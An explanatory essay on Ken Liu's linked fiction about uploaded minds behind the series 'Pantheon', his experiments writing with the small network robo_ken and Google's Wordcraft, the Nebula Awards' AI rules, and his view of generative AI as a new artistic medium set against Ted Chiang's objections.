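# Ken Liu's fiction on uploaded minds and his view of AI as a creative tool

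## The stories of uploaded minds and the series "Pantheon"

Ken Liu is an American writer of science fiction and fantasy. He studied English literature and computer science at Harvard College, graduated in 1998, and worked as an engineer at Microsoft and then at a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to the Wikipedia article *Ken Liu*, he then earned a Harvard law degree in 2004, practiced corporate law, consulted on technology lawsuits, and began writing full-time in 2017. By then his short story "The Paper Menagerie" (2011) had won the Hugo, Nebula and World Fantasy awards, and he had translated Liu Cixin's novel "The Three-Body Problem", which introduced many English-language readers to Chinese science fiction. The animated series "Pantheon" is based on six of his stories, set in a shared world where people leave their bodies and go on thinking inside computers.

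### Uploading and some neighboring terms

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology. In Liu's version, a machine scans a brain in enough detail to reproduce how it works, destroying the brain in the process, and a computer then runs the result. "Pantheon" calls such a mind an uploaded intelligence, or UI. A UI has had a childhood, has relatives, and may hold grudges.

Engineers build other AI systems from scratch, without copying anyone's brain. A large language model, the kind of system that runs ChatGPT, becomes able to write and converse by learning to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text. In debates about such systems, alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue, and existential risk is the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses control of its future. Alignment is an awkward fit for an uploaded intelligence (UI), because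 a UI already has aims formed in a human life, and the people who switch it on may have no right to change them.

### Six stories in one world

Liu names the six stories behind "Pantheon" on his page for *The Hidden Girl and Other Stories*, the 2020 collection that includes them, and says they share a universe. His bibliography, *Short Fiction*, lists their dates.

| Story | First publication | When it takes place |
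|---|---|---|
| "Altogether Elsewhere, Vast Herds of Reindeer" | *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, May/June 2011 | Centuries on, when nearly everyone lives in a data center |
| "Staying Behind" | *Clarkesworld*, October 2011 | The decades in which most people leave |
| "The Gods Will Not Be Chained" | *The End Is Nigh*, March 2014 | The time of the early uploads |
| "The Gods Will Not Be Slain" | *The End Is Now*, September 2014 | A war among uploaded minds |
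| "The Gods Have Not Died in Vain" | *The End Has Come*, May 2015 | After that war |
| "Seven Birthdays" | *Bridging Infinity*, November 2016 | From one childhood into the very far future |

Liu wrote the latest part of the timeline first. In October 2010 he announced the sale of his "first posthumanist story" in a blog post, *Altogether Elsewhere, Vast Herds of Reindeer* (2010), and said he was working on a prequel. Liu also counted the prequel, "Staying Behind", as the third in a series of stories about faith and reason. The Wikipedia article adds a seventh source for "Pantheon" that is not on Liu's own list, "Carthaginian Rose" (2002), his first published story, which also deals with uploading. The collection presents the linked stories out of order, with unrelated ones in between, and Martin Cahill's *Memory and Humanity in The Hidden Girl and Other Stories* (2020) describes readers as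 bouncing up and down the timeline.

### A father on a laptop

In "The Gods Will Not Be Chained," Maddie has had trouble at school since her father, David, died, and his laptop is all she has left of him, according to *Day 520* (2025), a blog post by a reader who came to the stories from the series. A stranger who begins to help her online, communicating in emoji, turns out to be David. His employer had scanned his brain and put the copy to work because it wanted to keep his skill as an engineer.

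Whether the copy is software or David is the kind of dispute familiar to Liu, a former corporate lawyer. If it is software, the company that made and paid for it may edit it or run it through the night. If it is David, the company is holding a man captive, and his widow, Ellen, can demand his return. Both sides could agree on every fact about the computer and still disagree about whether the copy is David.

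In the second story, "The Gods Will Not Be Slain", the uploaded minds fight one another. Liu wrote the trilogy for three anthologies set before, during and after the end of the world, and its plot follows that order. The uploaded minds keep the loyalties they had as people, which is why Maddie's father is in the war and the reader has a side to take. Liu describes the combat only vaguely, but the same blogger, in *Day 523* (2025), found it realistic enough to make the television version look "a little hokey by comparison".

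In "The Gods Have Not Died in Vain," most of which takes place in one small room, David is gone and Maddie has a sister, Mist. Mist was born in the cloud, a child of David and possibly of many other minds, and according to *Day 525* (2025) she inherited David's love of Maddie and Ellen along with other traits. The critic Ben Berman Ghan observes in *Strange Horizons* that Mist's existence reassures Maddie that the copy of her father had been conscious, since he could make a child. Her inference is weak, though understandable in a grieving daughter. Programs can produce other programs, and a faithful enough copy of David would pass on his tenderness whether or not it felt any.

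### The people who refuse

The narrator of "Staying Behind" has settled the same doubt and calls people who upload "the dead". The narrator lives in Lowell, Massachusetts, and was born in the year Adam Ever, founder of a company named Everlasting, became the first man to upload. The procedure leaves a corpse with a ruined brain, and governments argue over whether it is murder. The old and the terminally ill upload first, and millions line up after the price falls.

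War and collapse follow, though no machine attacks anyone. Half the country empties, commodity prices plunge, and armies conquer and reconquer what remains. Those who stay retreat into small towns and defend them against looters. The uploaded send leaflets, then messages over the network, and finally shuttles for anyone who wants to leave.

The narrator's mother, dying at home, has made her children promise that nobody will turn her into "a recording". Her husband argues that an upload who dislikes the new life can still ask to be suspended or erased, whereas death allows no second thoughts. This is a good argument if the upload would still be her, but if not, she is dead either way and cannot reconsider. At night he has her carried out to the shuttle that will take her to be uploaded, while he wrestles his son to the ground and the son screams that the choice is hers.

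A week after the father follows the mother, an email arrives in which she says she was wrong. She writes that she is ecstatic, that she can now feel her husband's love directly instead of hearing about it, and that people were always patterns of electrons, so it hardly matters whether a brain or a chip holds the pattern. Her daughter Laura cries over the letter. The narrator feels nothing and takes it for propaganda. Liu gives the reader no way to tell whether it comes from a woman who tried the new life and changed her mind or from an imitation designed to attract recruits.

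The refusers' losses are easier to measure, and Liu describes them exactly. The high school has twelve students. The network once reached San Francisco and now connects fewer than a thousand computers, none beyond Maine. People repair the town generator with parts from the ruins of Boston, where even the looters are old and childless. The teenagers study in the local textile museum, because one day there will be no more old clothes to scavenge. The narrator's wife, Carol, finally asks him what their daughter will do when the last bottle of aspirin is empty, and calls their life a re-enactment of something that never was.

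An early scene sets up that complaint. On holiday in the Southwest, the family buys a hand-coiled pot. The mother admires it as part of a living tradition, but the father replies that anyone who does things exactly as their ancestors did has become a fossil. Years later the daughter, Lucy, sews herself a white prom dress with a black print, much like the pot. She wears it on the night she runs away to upload.

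The father catches up with his daughter at the shuttle and points a gun at her. "This is my choice," she tells him. "Not yours." He had screamed almost the same words at his own father. Liu then cuts to the morning, when the clearing is empty and the parents are sitting together on the grass, without narrating what happened in between. The forest around them is thriving, as his mother had also promised in her letter.

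### A child who never had a body

"Altogether Elsewhere, Vast Herds of Reindeer" is narrated by Renée, a digital mind who has always lived in the Data Center. She has eight parents, and she attributes her gift for mathematics to one of them and her impatience to another. In a process resembling heredity, the adults break their minds down into component algorithms, and each contributes some to be shuffled and combined into a new person unlike any of them. Renée finds stories about life in the flesh terrifying. She has explored spaces of many dimensions at school and cannot see what a planet with only three could offer.

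Renée's mother, Sophia, is an "Ancient" who lived in a body for twenty-six years. She has come to tell Renée that she is leaving for good. A probe will take twenty-five years to reach the star Gliese 581, and its signal of safe arrival will take another twenty to reach Earth. A transmitter will then send Sophia's mind there at the speed of light, to live in a robot that must eventually fail. She cannot come back because there is only enough antimatter fuel for a small probe, not one carrying a transmitter strong enough to send a mind home. Mother and daughter therefore have forty-five years left together, which is almost nothing to Renée, who expects to live forever.

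Renée asks whether there will now be another Sophia. There won't, because nobody in this world has managed to copy a consciousness without destroying the original. This rule recalls the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, which forbids exact copies of an unknown quantum state. "It won't be a copy of me," Sophia tells Renée. "It will be me." The rule lets Liu avoid the standard puzzle in which two identical people wake up and both claim the same past. But the lack of a second Sophia does not prove that the first one survived, and the narrator of "Staying Behind" would say that she died at twenty-six and that something else is about to be broadcast.

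Sophia herself thinks the uploaded have lost something. She says they have turned inward and forgotten the stars. Her complaint is harder to dismiss than his because she has lived both in a body and as an upload.

"Seven Birthdays" extends the same family trouble over a much longer span. It begins with a seven-year-old girl waiting for a mother whose work keeps her away. Each later birthday comes at seven times the age of the one before, ending with her 823,543rd, which raises the question of how much a person can change and still be that girl. In *Bridging Infinity* (2016), a post named after the anthology in which the story appeared, Liu wrote that he thought it was the best story he had written that year.

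### Hopeful and unhopeful readings

Ghan reads the sequence optimistically. He regards the narrator of "Staying Behind" as a liberal humanist, meaning someone who believes that only human beings with firm boundaries around them have judgment and free will. Ghan thinks such a man needs an enemy to know who he is, so the narrator calls uploaded people "the dead" even though they think. When his other arguments fail, he claims that there are no children where they live. Renée, a child in the Data Center, later disproves this. In Ghan's view, the division between "us" and "them" has largely disappeared there, and nobody distinguishes minds that once had bodies from minds that never did.

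Ghan passes too quickly over the prejudice that survives among the bodiless in this story and has its own vocabulary. Renée's half-siblings, whom she calls "fractional", used to tease her for having an Ancient as a parent, and told her that unions between Ancients and "regular people" seldom worked out. She fought them until they stopped. Ghan is right that the narrator of "Staying Behind" gives no weight to Lucy's agency, but the first person in that story to override someone else's choice is the father who believes in uploading.

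The literary theorist Katherine Hayles, whose book "How We Became Posthuman" Ghan uses throughout, raises a deeper objection, though she was not writing about Liu. She distrusted any picture of a mind that leaves an inert body behind and carries on elsewhere, because such a mind is the old idea of the soul in technological form. The thinking she had in mind takes place between people and machines, including their bodies. Ghan concedes that Liu's uploads may look like the picture she rejected. He answers that Renée, mixed from many human and digital parents, is not a soul moving from one place to another, and that requiring a body brings back the soul as something the body contains. This answer works fairly well for Renée but not for Sophia, who goes from flesh to data center to robot and insists at each step that she is the same "me". Hayles's objection holds for Sophia, and the first generation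 of uploads looks much closer to the old idea of the soul than Ghan would like.

Cahill, reviewing the book for Tor.com, found wonder in the digital frontier but also "the heartache of leaving your known world behind". He describes the holdouts of "Staying Behind" without contempt, as people still committed to their lives while the world dies around them.

Liu would be content with this disagreement. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom*, he said that he deliberately writes fiction with "very little messaging" and takes it as a sign of success when readers attribute opposite views to him. He makes the same point in the preface to *The Hidden Girl*, where he writes that a legal brief leads the reader down one narrow path, while a good story should be more like an empty house that readers move into with their own baggage and rearrange to suit themselves.

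Readers can't infer from Carol's despair that Liu favors uploading, or from Sophia's longing for the stars that he opposes it, so his opinions have to come from his essays and interviews. Still, the stories are not entirely neutral. By letting Renée tell her own story, including her anger and hurt, Liu more or less obliges the reader to grant that she has an inner life, which the narrator in Lowell denies. Once readers have met her, the two stories are no longer evenly matched as arguments.

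### "Pantheon"

Craig Silverstein, a television producer whose credits include "Nikita" and "TURN: Washington's Spies", was the first person to rework the stories on a large scale. The American network AMC began developing a series from them in 2018, with a writers' room and a short animated presentation. In March 2020 it ordered two seasons of eight one-hour episodes, with Silverstein in charge. Liu reported the order in *AMC Greenlights Pantheon Based on My Stories* (2020) and praised the writers' room as possibly "one of the most fascinating storytelling innovations". He credits Silverstein with expanding the stories into the world of the show.

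Maddie and David remain at the center of the series, and Silverstein built a conspiracy thriller around them. Much of what he added concerns who may own a mind. A second young lead, Caspian, discovers that he is a clone of a technology company's dead founder, secretly raised by the company to finish the founder's work on uploading. A telecom company kidnaps Vinod Chanda, an engineer in Mumbai, and scans his brain against his will. He wakes inside a computer, and what was done to him gives his later violence a plain human motive. The show also depicts what Liu left vague, showing UIs as gods who battle in a virtual realm, often as Maddie sees them through her virtual-reality equipment.

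"Pantheon" premiered on the streaming services AMC+ and HIDIVE on September 1, 2022. AMC cancelled it in January 2023, although the second season was already finished. That season was first released later that year on Amazon's Prime Video in Australia and New Zealand. Netflix brought the show to American subscribers on November 22, 2024, when chatbots were in everyday use and its subject seemed much less remote.

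People who follow AI now tend to see the series as a story about their own field. *Myths from the Machine, with Ken Liu*, an interview in the newsletter Borealism, introduces it through artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as a person), digitized consciousness and the singularity, themes that it says seem to be "coming to a head". ChinaTalk calls "Pantheon" the favorite show of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. This is thin evidence that Altman admires the show, because ChinaTalk doesn't quote him and the same introduction credits the series to one of Liu's stories, while Liu lists six. ChinaTalk also doesn't say what Altman took from it.

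In the same interview, Liu draws a distinction that also complicates seeing "Pantheon" as a preview of large language models. Older science fiction assumed that an intelligent thing must be conscious and have a will. Liu considers today's models clearly intelligent but not conscious, and he finds this separation deeply strange. David, Chanda and Mist fit the older assumption, because the drama depends on their being conscious minds who can be wronged.

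## How Liu has written with machines

Before 2000, Liu was signing his emails with computer-generated lines of verse. In an Uncanny Magazine interview titled *Ken Liu*, he recalled writing a script that "babbled bits of poetry" using Markov chains built from the collected works of Emily Dickinson and Edna St. Vincent Millay. A Markov chain picks each word at random, in proportion to how often that word followed the current one in the source text. It doesn't take earlier words into account, so neighboring words sound right together while the line as a whole wanders. Liu later ran Twitter bots that produced what he called almost-poems, and he followed NaNoGenMo, a yearly event in which programmers write code that generates a novel.

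### "Real Artists"

Liu's early story about machine-made art is much gloomier than his email signatures. He announced it in a blog post, *"Real Artists" in TRSF* (2011). TRSF was the special science-fiction publication from MIT's Technology Review in which the story first appeared. In the version later published by the podcast Escape Pod, *Real Artists* (2013), a young filmmaker named Sophia interviews at Semaphore Pictures, whose films she has loved since she was seven. The creative director, Len Palladon, has sent for her because she re-edited the studio's first film, without permission, so that girls would enjoy it as much as boys. He has her sign secrecy agreements and takes her to a projection booth above a small theater, where about thirty people are watching an unfinished film.

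A camera points at every seat. Software estimates each viewer's pulse, blood pressure and mood from tiny changes in the face, and plots them against the film frame by frame. A computer named Big Semi compares these curves with those of past hits, replaces the parts that missed their targets, and screens the film again. It starts from a random premise, such as cowboys and dinosaurs, and needs about a hundred thousand rounds to finish a film. Years after Liu wrote this, AI companies began using a similar loop to adjust chatbots toward the answers that human raters preferred.

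Sophia is offered a job as an audience member. Drugs will make her forget each version so that she can react freshly to the next. A professor once told her that an artist's most valuable tool was taste, which had made her hate her own student films. Semaphore agrees, and wants only her taste. Palladon assures her that a real artist will do anything for a great vision, "even if it's just sitting still in a dark room."

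His argument fails because nobody at Semaphore has a vision. Big Semi has no personal history and nothing it wants to put into a film. The cameras record the viewers' reactions, but nobody asks their opinion, so they never decide anything. Palladon's T-shirt shows John Henry, the railroad laborer who beat a steam hammer in a race and died of exhaustion. Liu ends the story before Sophia gives her answer.

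Liu's list of *Essays* includes "Let's Write a Story Together, MacBook", which he published in the magazine Clarkesworld on January 1, 2015. But by his own account, he did not write in collaboration with an intelligent machine until 2020.

### Building robo_ken

During the pandemic, Liu went for months without being able to write fiction and begged for one extension after another. With two weeks left before he missed another deadline, he decided to try something he had never done, and spent a week on a crash course in the available software. He had no graphics card fit for anything elaborate, so he used TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, to build a very simple neural network that he named robo_ken.

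Liu trained the network on all the fiction he had written and nothing else. He explained that text from the internet would have complicated the copyright status of the output, adding, "I am a lawyer, after all." In a 2025 interview, The Star's *Silkpunk creator Ken Liu takes on AI*, he called robo_ken a "silly model" and said that his own works were not enough data to train something coherent.

Robo_ken generated text one character at a time. A network of this kind scores every character that might come next in a stretch of text. The program draws one according to the scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Robo_ken had no list of words to choose from, so it had to spell out each one.

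After the model had trained for about five days, Liu typed in some seed words, including "winter", "books" and "hope". The reply began, "She put the questions sitting in front of my nostellance." The sentence is almost grammatical, and "nostellance" looks like an English word, which is about as much as one can expect from a letter-by-letter method. Liu was disappointed because he had hoped for help with his deadline, and this was "not even in the same solar system as GPT-3", OpenAI's large language model of that year.

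### Temperature

Liu let the program continue, adjusting a setting called temperature to control how random the output was. Before choosing a letter, the program divides each possible letter's score by the temperature. It then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each result and gives each letter a probability proportional to the answer.

Suppose three candidate letters have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, e raised to each score is about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the letters get probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by 0.5 gives 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 87, 12 and 2 percent. At temperature 2, the probabilities are closer together, at about 51, 31 and 19 percent.

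The effect grows with each letter. If each letter of a five-letter word had these odds, the program would choose the top-scoring letter every time in only 13 percent of attempts at temperature 1, but in 49 percent at temperature 0.5. At a very low temperature, the text tends to repeat the same safe phrases. Liu was looking for a setting that avoided both gibberish and repetition.

### From babble to a story

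Some of robo_ken's most coherent sentences sounded to Liu like slightly twisted advice. They reminded him of "250 Things an Architect Should Know", a list by the architecture critic Michael Sorkin, who had died of COVID-19. Liu decided to make his own list. It felt incomplete, so he invented a machine that might have written it and a woman who might have built the machine.

The result, *50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know*, opens with an obituary for WHEEP-3, a neural network famous for criticizing the AI industry. Its creator, Jody Reynolds Tran, publishes its remarks under her own name, then produces logs proving that the machine wrote every word. WHEEP-3 later generates thousands of "seeds", strings of almost meaningful text such as "Dinoated concentration crusch the dead gods." It insists that other AIs should train on them to become more thoughtful. Many do, although few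 of the studies that find a benefit can be repeated. When Tran retires, she mentions that she wrote nearly all the seeds herself. The dispute reaches a court, which pleads, "Is there an author in this courtroom?" Tran eventually retracts her claim and calls it performance art, but everyone has already chosen a side.

In real life, Liu wrote the seeds himself. He studied robo_ken's output, exaggerated its weirdness, and added errors by banging on the keyboard. The network wrote about 10 percent of the finished text, mostly in the list of advice, where readers would be less likely to suspect it. The list has fewer than 400 words in a story of about 1,800, so robo_ken must have written roughly a quarter to a half of the list.

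Liu identifies item 25, "I never expected to sell my rational numbers," as one of these lines, and he did not edit it. He says that he doesn't quite know what it means, but that it starts to "almost make sense" whenever he stares at it. Item 26 is "Accepting that most humans will never get the joke." Either Liu or the machine could have written item 26, but Liu placed it after item 25, which turns a random sentence into a joke that readers can worry about missing. He chose the lines, put them in order, and invented a character they could belong to, so his part in the collaboration was much larger than the audience's in "Real Artists".

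The story appeared in Uncanny in November 2020 and, according to Liu's bibliography, was a finalist for a Locus Award. Liu included it in his 2026 collection "The Passing of the Dragon and Other Stories", which Illinois Public Media's *Sci-fi author Ken Liu on his writing, AI, and sentient toasters* calls a book about art and artificial intelligence. An author's note still describes robo_ken and the 10 percent.

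### Google's writing assistant

Liu next wrote with a far more capable machine, which he had no part in building. In 2022, Google paid him and 12 other professional writers to each write a short story with Wordcraft, a text editor connected to the company's large language model LaMDA. *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes the project. The writers had eight weeks and no instructions on how to use the tool. They kept journals, and the researchers interviewed each of them before and after.

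Liu hoped the tool would offer alternative phrasings and let him steer it toward references from outside North America. He asked it for a verb meaning "bolting forward", for lists of things on sale in a shop, and for the name of a syndrome in which someone falsely believes that a child is trapped inside an ATM. He thought the chat window worked well as a "thesaurus, quote finder, and general research assistant". Its output also included a promise to get back to him "in a few days", which it could not do.

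Liu got more out of Wordcraft's suggestions by treating them as an improviser would, accepting each one and answering "Yes, and …", which led him in directions he hadn't planned. Even so, he was among the writers who used Wordcraft mainly for ideas and wrote most of the text themselves. In his journal, he describes attributing intention to LaMDA as "a form of magical thinking" that nevertheless served as mental scaffolding while he worked. Google published the finished story, "Evaluative Soliloquies", on its *Wordcraft Writers Workshop* site with the other twelve stories.

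The writers judged the tool harshly, even though Google ran the study on its own product. Nearly all of them noticed a bland default voice, and several compared its suggestions to a novice's fan fiction. Nelly Geraldine García-Rosas was writing a lesbian romance, and the tool kept suggesting that she add a man or have the women discuss friendship. It suggested a character called Sarah for every participant's story because the examples built into its controls used that name. Joseph Mosconi preferred smaller, older models because their mistakes gave him more ideas. Liu found robo_ken useful, which is some support for Mosconi's view.

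Some of these faults were due to the limits of the technology in 2022. The version of LaMDA in Wordcraft could take in only 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, less than the length of some of the stories, whereas current models can take in whole novels. The blandness came from how the model was trained. Ippolito and colleagues point out that training rewards a model equally for reproducing good and bad prose, and that Google had also tuned LaMDA to be safe and sensible. Liu told them that good writing is "transgressive" and that a good writing partner should be too.

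### Liu's practice now, and the Nebula rule

In the 2025 interview with The Star, Liu says that he never uses AI to draft, "because it's not interesting to me." He experiments with it as a possible new medium and uses it as "a crude beta reader" (a test reader who comments on work in progress). He labels any AI-generated text he publishes. He told Illinois Public Media in 2024 that he doesn't plan his books in detail and has to find out what a story is by writing it: "My first draft is my outline." This helps explain why he doesn't draft with AI, since he would be giving up the part of the work in which he discovers the story.

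The Nebula Awards, one of which Liu won for "The Paper Menagerie", briefly allowed works written partly with large language models if their authors disclosed it. On December 19, 2025, the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA, 2025), which gives the awards, announced that works written wholly with these models were ineligible, while authors who had used them at any point in the writing had to say so and let voters judge. Gizmodo reported that several authors and fans condemned this as a half measure, and the board changed the rules the same day. The new rules, which Ristau (2025) set out in *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards*, exclude works written "either wholly or partially" by such tools. Authors must still disclose any use "during the writing process", but doing so now disqualifies the work.

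The rule does not apply to "50 Things." SFWA's *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules* apply from the 2025 award year and assign each story to the year it was first published, so the 2026 reprint does not count as a new work. A new story made in the same way would clearly be "partially" machine-written. Whether robo_ken is a large language model is less clear. It predicts text, so it is a language model, but it is hardly a large one, and the rules define neither term.

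The argument would probably fail. Guidance on SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026) page uses the broader term "Generative AI (including Large Language Models)" and disqualifies any work for which such a tool created draft language or an author pasted in text from one. Item 25 fits that description exactly. The awards commissioner interprets the rules, subject to appeal, and would have little reason to exempt a model for being small.

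One answer offered in SFWA's survey of writers is that they cannot use AI ethically because companies developed it through piracy or because it harms the environment and marginalized people. These objections do not apply to robo_ken, a tiny network that Liu trained on his own work. Another answer would allow generative AI case by case where it is "a critical part of the story", which is close to the reason Liu gives in his author's note. The amended rule makes no such exception, whatever the source of the training data, because the association wants the awards to honor human creation.

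The rule could also affect Liu's current habits. Asking a chatbot for comments on a draft adds no words to the page, but on a literal reading of the rule, it still counts as using a large language model during the writing process. SFWA permits spellcheckers and database searches and forbids automated rewriting, but its guidance does not mention beta readers.

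## AI as a new artistic medium

Liu keeps AI out of his drafting, but he expects it to become an art form. He made the case in "The Cinematograph and the Noematograph", an essay Big Think published on April 8, 2025. In his list of essays, Liu describes generative AI as "a subjectivity-capturing machine" that could transform what human artists do.

### From the cinematograph to the noematograph

The essay starts in Paris in December 1895, when the brothers Auguste and Louis Lumière showed a paying audience films of ordinary events, such as workers leaving the family's factory. Each film lasted less than a minute. The brothers' machine, the cinematograph, both recorded and projected moving scenes. Georges Méliès, a stage magician who owned a theater, was in the audience and saw that a device built to record life could also show things that could never happen. He soon began stopping the camera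 mid-scene to make people appear to vanish, and in 1902 he made a film about astronomers traveling to the moon.

Liu uses the history of film to distinguish a tool from a medium. A tool helps artists make existing kinds of work, while a medium makes new kinds possible. A camera pointed at a stage is a tool for theater, because it lets more people see the same play. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes a conversation with Nils Gilman in which Liu lists some techniques that came later, including reaction shots, montages and cuts. He says film can put audiences "in perspectives that they normally can never be in", which changed how a character could be present in a story.

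The cinematograph captured movement and played it back, and Liu thinks AI does the same for subjectivity, the particular point of view of a mind. He calls such a machine a noematograph, from the Greek "noema", the content of a thought.

The comparison with film mostly resolves the apparent conflict between this and his view that language models have no subjectivity of their own. A reel of film contains only still pictures, but the audience sees a man running. Similarly, a model could hold patterns left by people who had points of view without having a point of view itself.

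The media theorist Lev Manovich (2025) took a similar position that same month in *Artificial Subjectivity*, writing that language models automatically produce the appearance of a thinking, feeling person, which authors in older media had to craft deliberately. This both helps and hinders artists. The writers who tried Google's Wordcraft kept getting a bland default voice, and anyone who wants another point of view has to work against it.

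### A poem under several agendas

Liu tested the idea on translation, one of his own professions. In January 2025 he asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to translate a poem by the Tang dynasty poet Chen Zi'ang, then repeated the request under several stated agendas. Classical Chinese verse often omits pronouns and does not mark tense or number. English usually requires them, so a translator has to decide who is speaking and when, and each decision favors one reading of the poem.

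Only the agenda changes while the poem and the machine stay the same. For Liu, the exercise illustrates that AI can play back a point of view as well as a text. A stricter test would repeat each agenda many times, because ChatGPT varies its wording even when the instructions stay the same. Liu also supplied the agendas. This fits the camera analogy, since someone behind a camera decides where to point it, but it means ChatGPT was working from a position he had described. The result could have been a caricature of a translator with that agenda and still have passed the test.

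### Absorbing to make, dull to look at

Liu finds making things with AI much more interesting than looking at the results. In the May 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, he says that people enjoy using AI to make art for themselves, but they rarely enjoy sharing it, and nobody else much wants to see it. He calls AI a "desire-fulfilling machine". For example, it can make someone a longed-for film of their favorite novel starring their favorite actors, which no studio will make for one customer and nobody else will care about. Liu puts AI boyfriends and other companions in the same category, as fiction that a person writes with a machine for an audience of one.

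Liu uses portraiture as a precedent. For most of history, people who were neither rich nor famous had to rely on a relative to draw them, which is why our picture of Jane Austen is a rather poor one by her sister. Then cameras gave middle-class families cheap portraits, and now everyone takes selfies. Liu cheerfully calls selfies "slop", the usual insult for mass-produced AI content, but they still matter to the people in them.

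Liu expects art made with AI to be personal and participatory, because if most of the pleasure lies in steering the machine, the audience has to do some of the steering. He says human artists will keep pursuing their own visions and leave AI to fulfill individual desires. This division is too neat, since many human writers make a living by giving readers what they want, as romance novelists do when they promise a happy ending.

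Liu told ChinaTalk that typing a prompt and accepting the result, as people do now, has "no craft to it". He wants artists to be able to place a generator precisely within its latent space, the model's internal map, on which similar things lie close together. He also wants them to control the chain of associations that leads to the model's output, much as a photographer adjusts the settings, poses the sitter and frames the shot. A prompt selects only a large region of the map, and the model determines the exact spot. The temperature setting that Liu adjusted on robo_ken gave him real but crude control, because it changed the randomness of every letter at once.

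Liu doesn't expect better controls soon. In an interview that The Star republished in November 2025, he said learning to work with AI as a medium would take years, "perhaps even decades", and that most people who saw the first photographs or motion pictures could not have imagined what would follow.

### The engravers

Liu argues that slop will not destroy art, since people have lived with slop for more than a century. He told ChinaTalk that before photography, a person might see a few hundred images in a lifetime, all made by hand. People now see vast numbers every day, mostly clip art and reproductions, yet they still make and value art.

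Liu admits that photographic printing ruined many artists. Engravers, whom he calls great artists, had translated paintings and drawings into printing plates by hand until photographic methods took their work away. He expects another difficult transition now. On Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, he said there was "no question" that machines would take over many jobs in the more clichéd parts of the arts, and that people might consume even more of the results. He expects work whose purpose is to push beyond cliché to survive. If machines ever manage that too, he would welcome it, because he would like to know how the universe looks to a toaster.

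The engravers don't fit this forecast very well. They lost their living, regardless of skill or originality, because their customers wanted an accurate copy and a camera could make one more cheaply. By that standard, a job is at risk when the buyer cares only about the product. Literary translators have reason to worry however good they are, since they carry a work from one form into another much as engravers did.

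### "All That We See or Seem" and the egolet

Liu wrote about an artist who makes this participatory kind of art in "All That We See or Seem", a thriller published in October 2025. According to Lightspeed's *Book Review*, the missing woman at its center, Elli, is a famous "oneirofex", an artist who creates communal dreams with the help of AI. A crowd dreaming together under one artist's guidance would at least avoid the problem that nobody enjoys other people's AI creations.

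*All That We See or Seem* (Liu, 2025) also imagines the controls that Liu says are missing. In an extract, Julia repairs a school's infected language model by walking around inside it in mixed-reality glasses. She asks for the seventh graders' grades, and her question moves through the dark as a streak of light. Its ripples reveal the model's structure, and Talos spots a shadow where a computer worm has done damage. The narrator says that a sense of control mattered more to the success of such systems than sensory immersion did.

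Nearly everyone in the book has a personal AI, and Reactor's review describes these assistants as de facto extensions of their owners. Liu told ChinaTalk that most of them are subscription services whose makers keep the data, whereas Julia built hers, Talos, and runs it on her own hardware. He calls Talos an egolet, an AI likeness of a person that is trained on that person's choices and refusals and that only that person controls. Julia uses it to examine her present and past selves.

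Liu argues that an egolet needs more than an artist's published work. "For everything I say, there are ten things I've decided not to say," he told ChinaTalk. A model trained on his books and interviews has no record of what he rejected, so it will produce things he would have thrown away. People have built such models of him, and he found that they sounded nothing like him. An egolet of a painter would need a record of the whole process, including the brushstrokes the painter covered up and the order of every step. Few people would hand over material that private to a technology company, so Liu concludes that the owner must control the training, the hardware and the data.

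At the Singapore Writers Festival in 2025, Liu described copying as part of how artists learn and transform what they inherit, according to the Daily Tribune's *Ken Liu on art, machines, and the meaning of copying* (2025). He criticizes these models for having too little of the person to copy, not for imitating.

That is partly right. Developers already routinely train chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but an author's imitators don't have the work the author rejected. A large body of published work does reveal something about those rejections, though. If a novelist never uses a twist ending in thirty books, a model trained on those books will seldom write one. But the books don't show whether she tried such endings and cut them or never thought of them, and a likeness meant for self-examination would need that information.

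### Ted Chiang and the dilution of intention

Ted Chiang, author of the novella "Story of Your Life", has argued for the past two years that generative AI and art are incompatible. In Andrew Erickson's interview *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025), Chiang defines art as "a concentrated form of intention". He argues that generative AI dilutes that intention because it turns small inputs into large outputs.

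He had estimated in 2024 that a ten-thousand-word story takes something like ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt about a hundred, so the program has to fill in the rest. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage on his weblog.

Chiang also makes an argument about audiences, asking Erickson's listeners to imagine a machine that makes a moving picture at every press of a button. He doubts that anyone could be enraptured each time, because knowing that another picture is one press away makes them all disposable. At Columbia University in April 2026, he said that he would spend more time on a Facebook comment than on anything from a language model. According to Amy Meng, who covered the talk for the student publication Bwog, his reason was that a person presumably put more time into the comment, so it deserves more of his attention. *Award-winning author Ted Chiang to Columbia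 students* (2026), from Columbia's Asian American Initiative, reports his closing advice as "write your own fiction; do not use AI."

Liu already concedes much of this. He too thinks prompting involves no craft, and he expects people to keep caring about the human behind a work. The complaint about attention also doesn't apply to personalized fiction, since its only reader is the person who asked for it. Chiang would still object. He told the Columbia audience that people who produce fiction or paintings with generative AI erode their own ability to recognize what self-expression involves.

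Liu and Chiang want similar controls. Chiang told Erickson that a good interface offers as many degrees of freedom as the thing it controls, as a pilot's yoke does for an airplane, and that a short text prompt offers far too few. He accepts that software might one day open up new genres for artists, as the electric guitar did for musicians without making them play faster, but he is sure that it "will not involve generative AI". Liu's hope, however, depends on someone being able to add fine controls to generative AI.

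Chiang's argument doesn't justify that much certainty. Getting large outputs from small inputs is how people use these models today, and a camera also produces a detailed picture at the press of a button. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, his 2024 New Yorker essay, Chiang himself suspects that early photography did not look like an artistic medium because nobody could yet see how many choices it offered. Liu says much the same about AI now.

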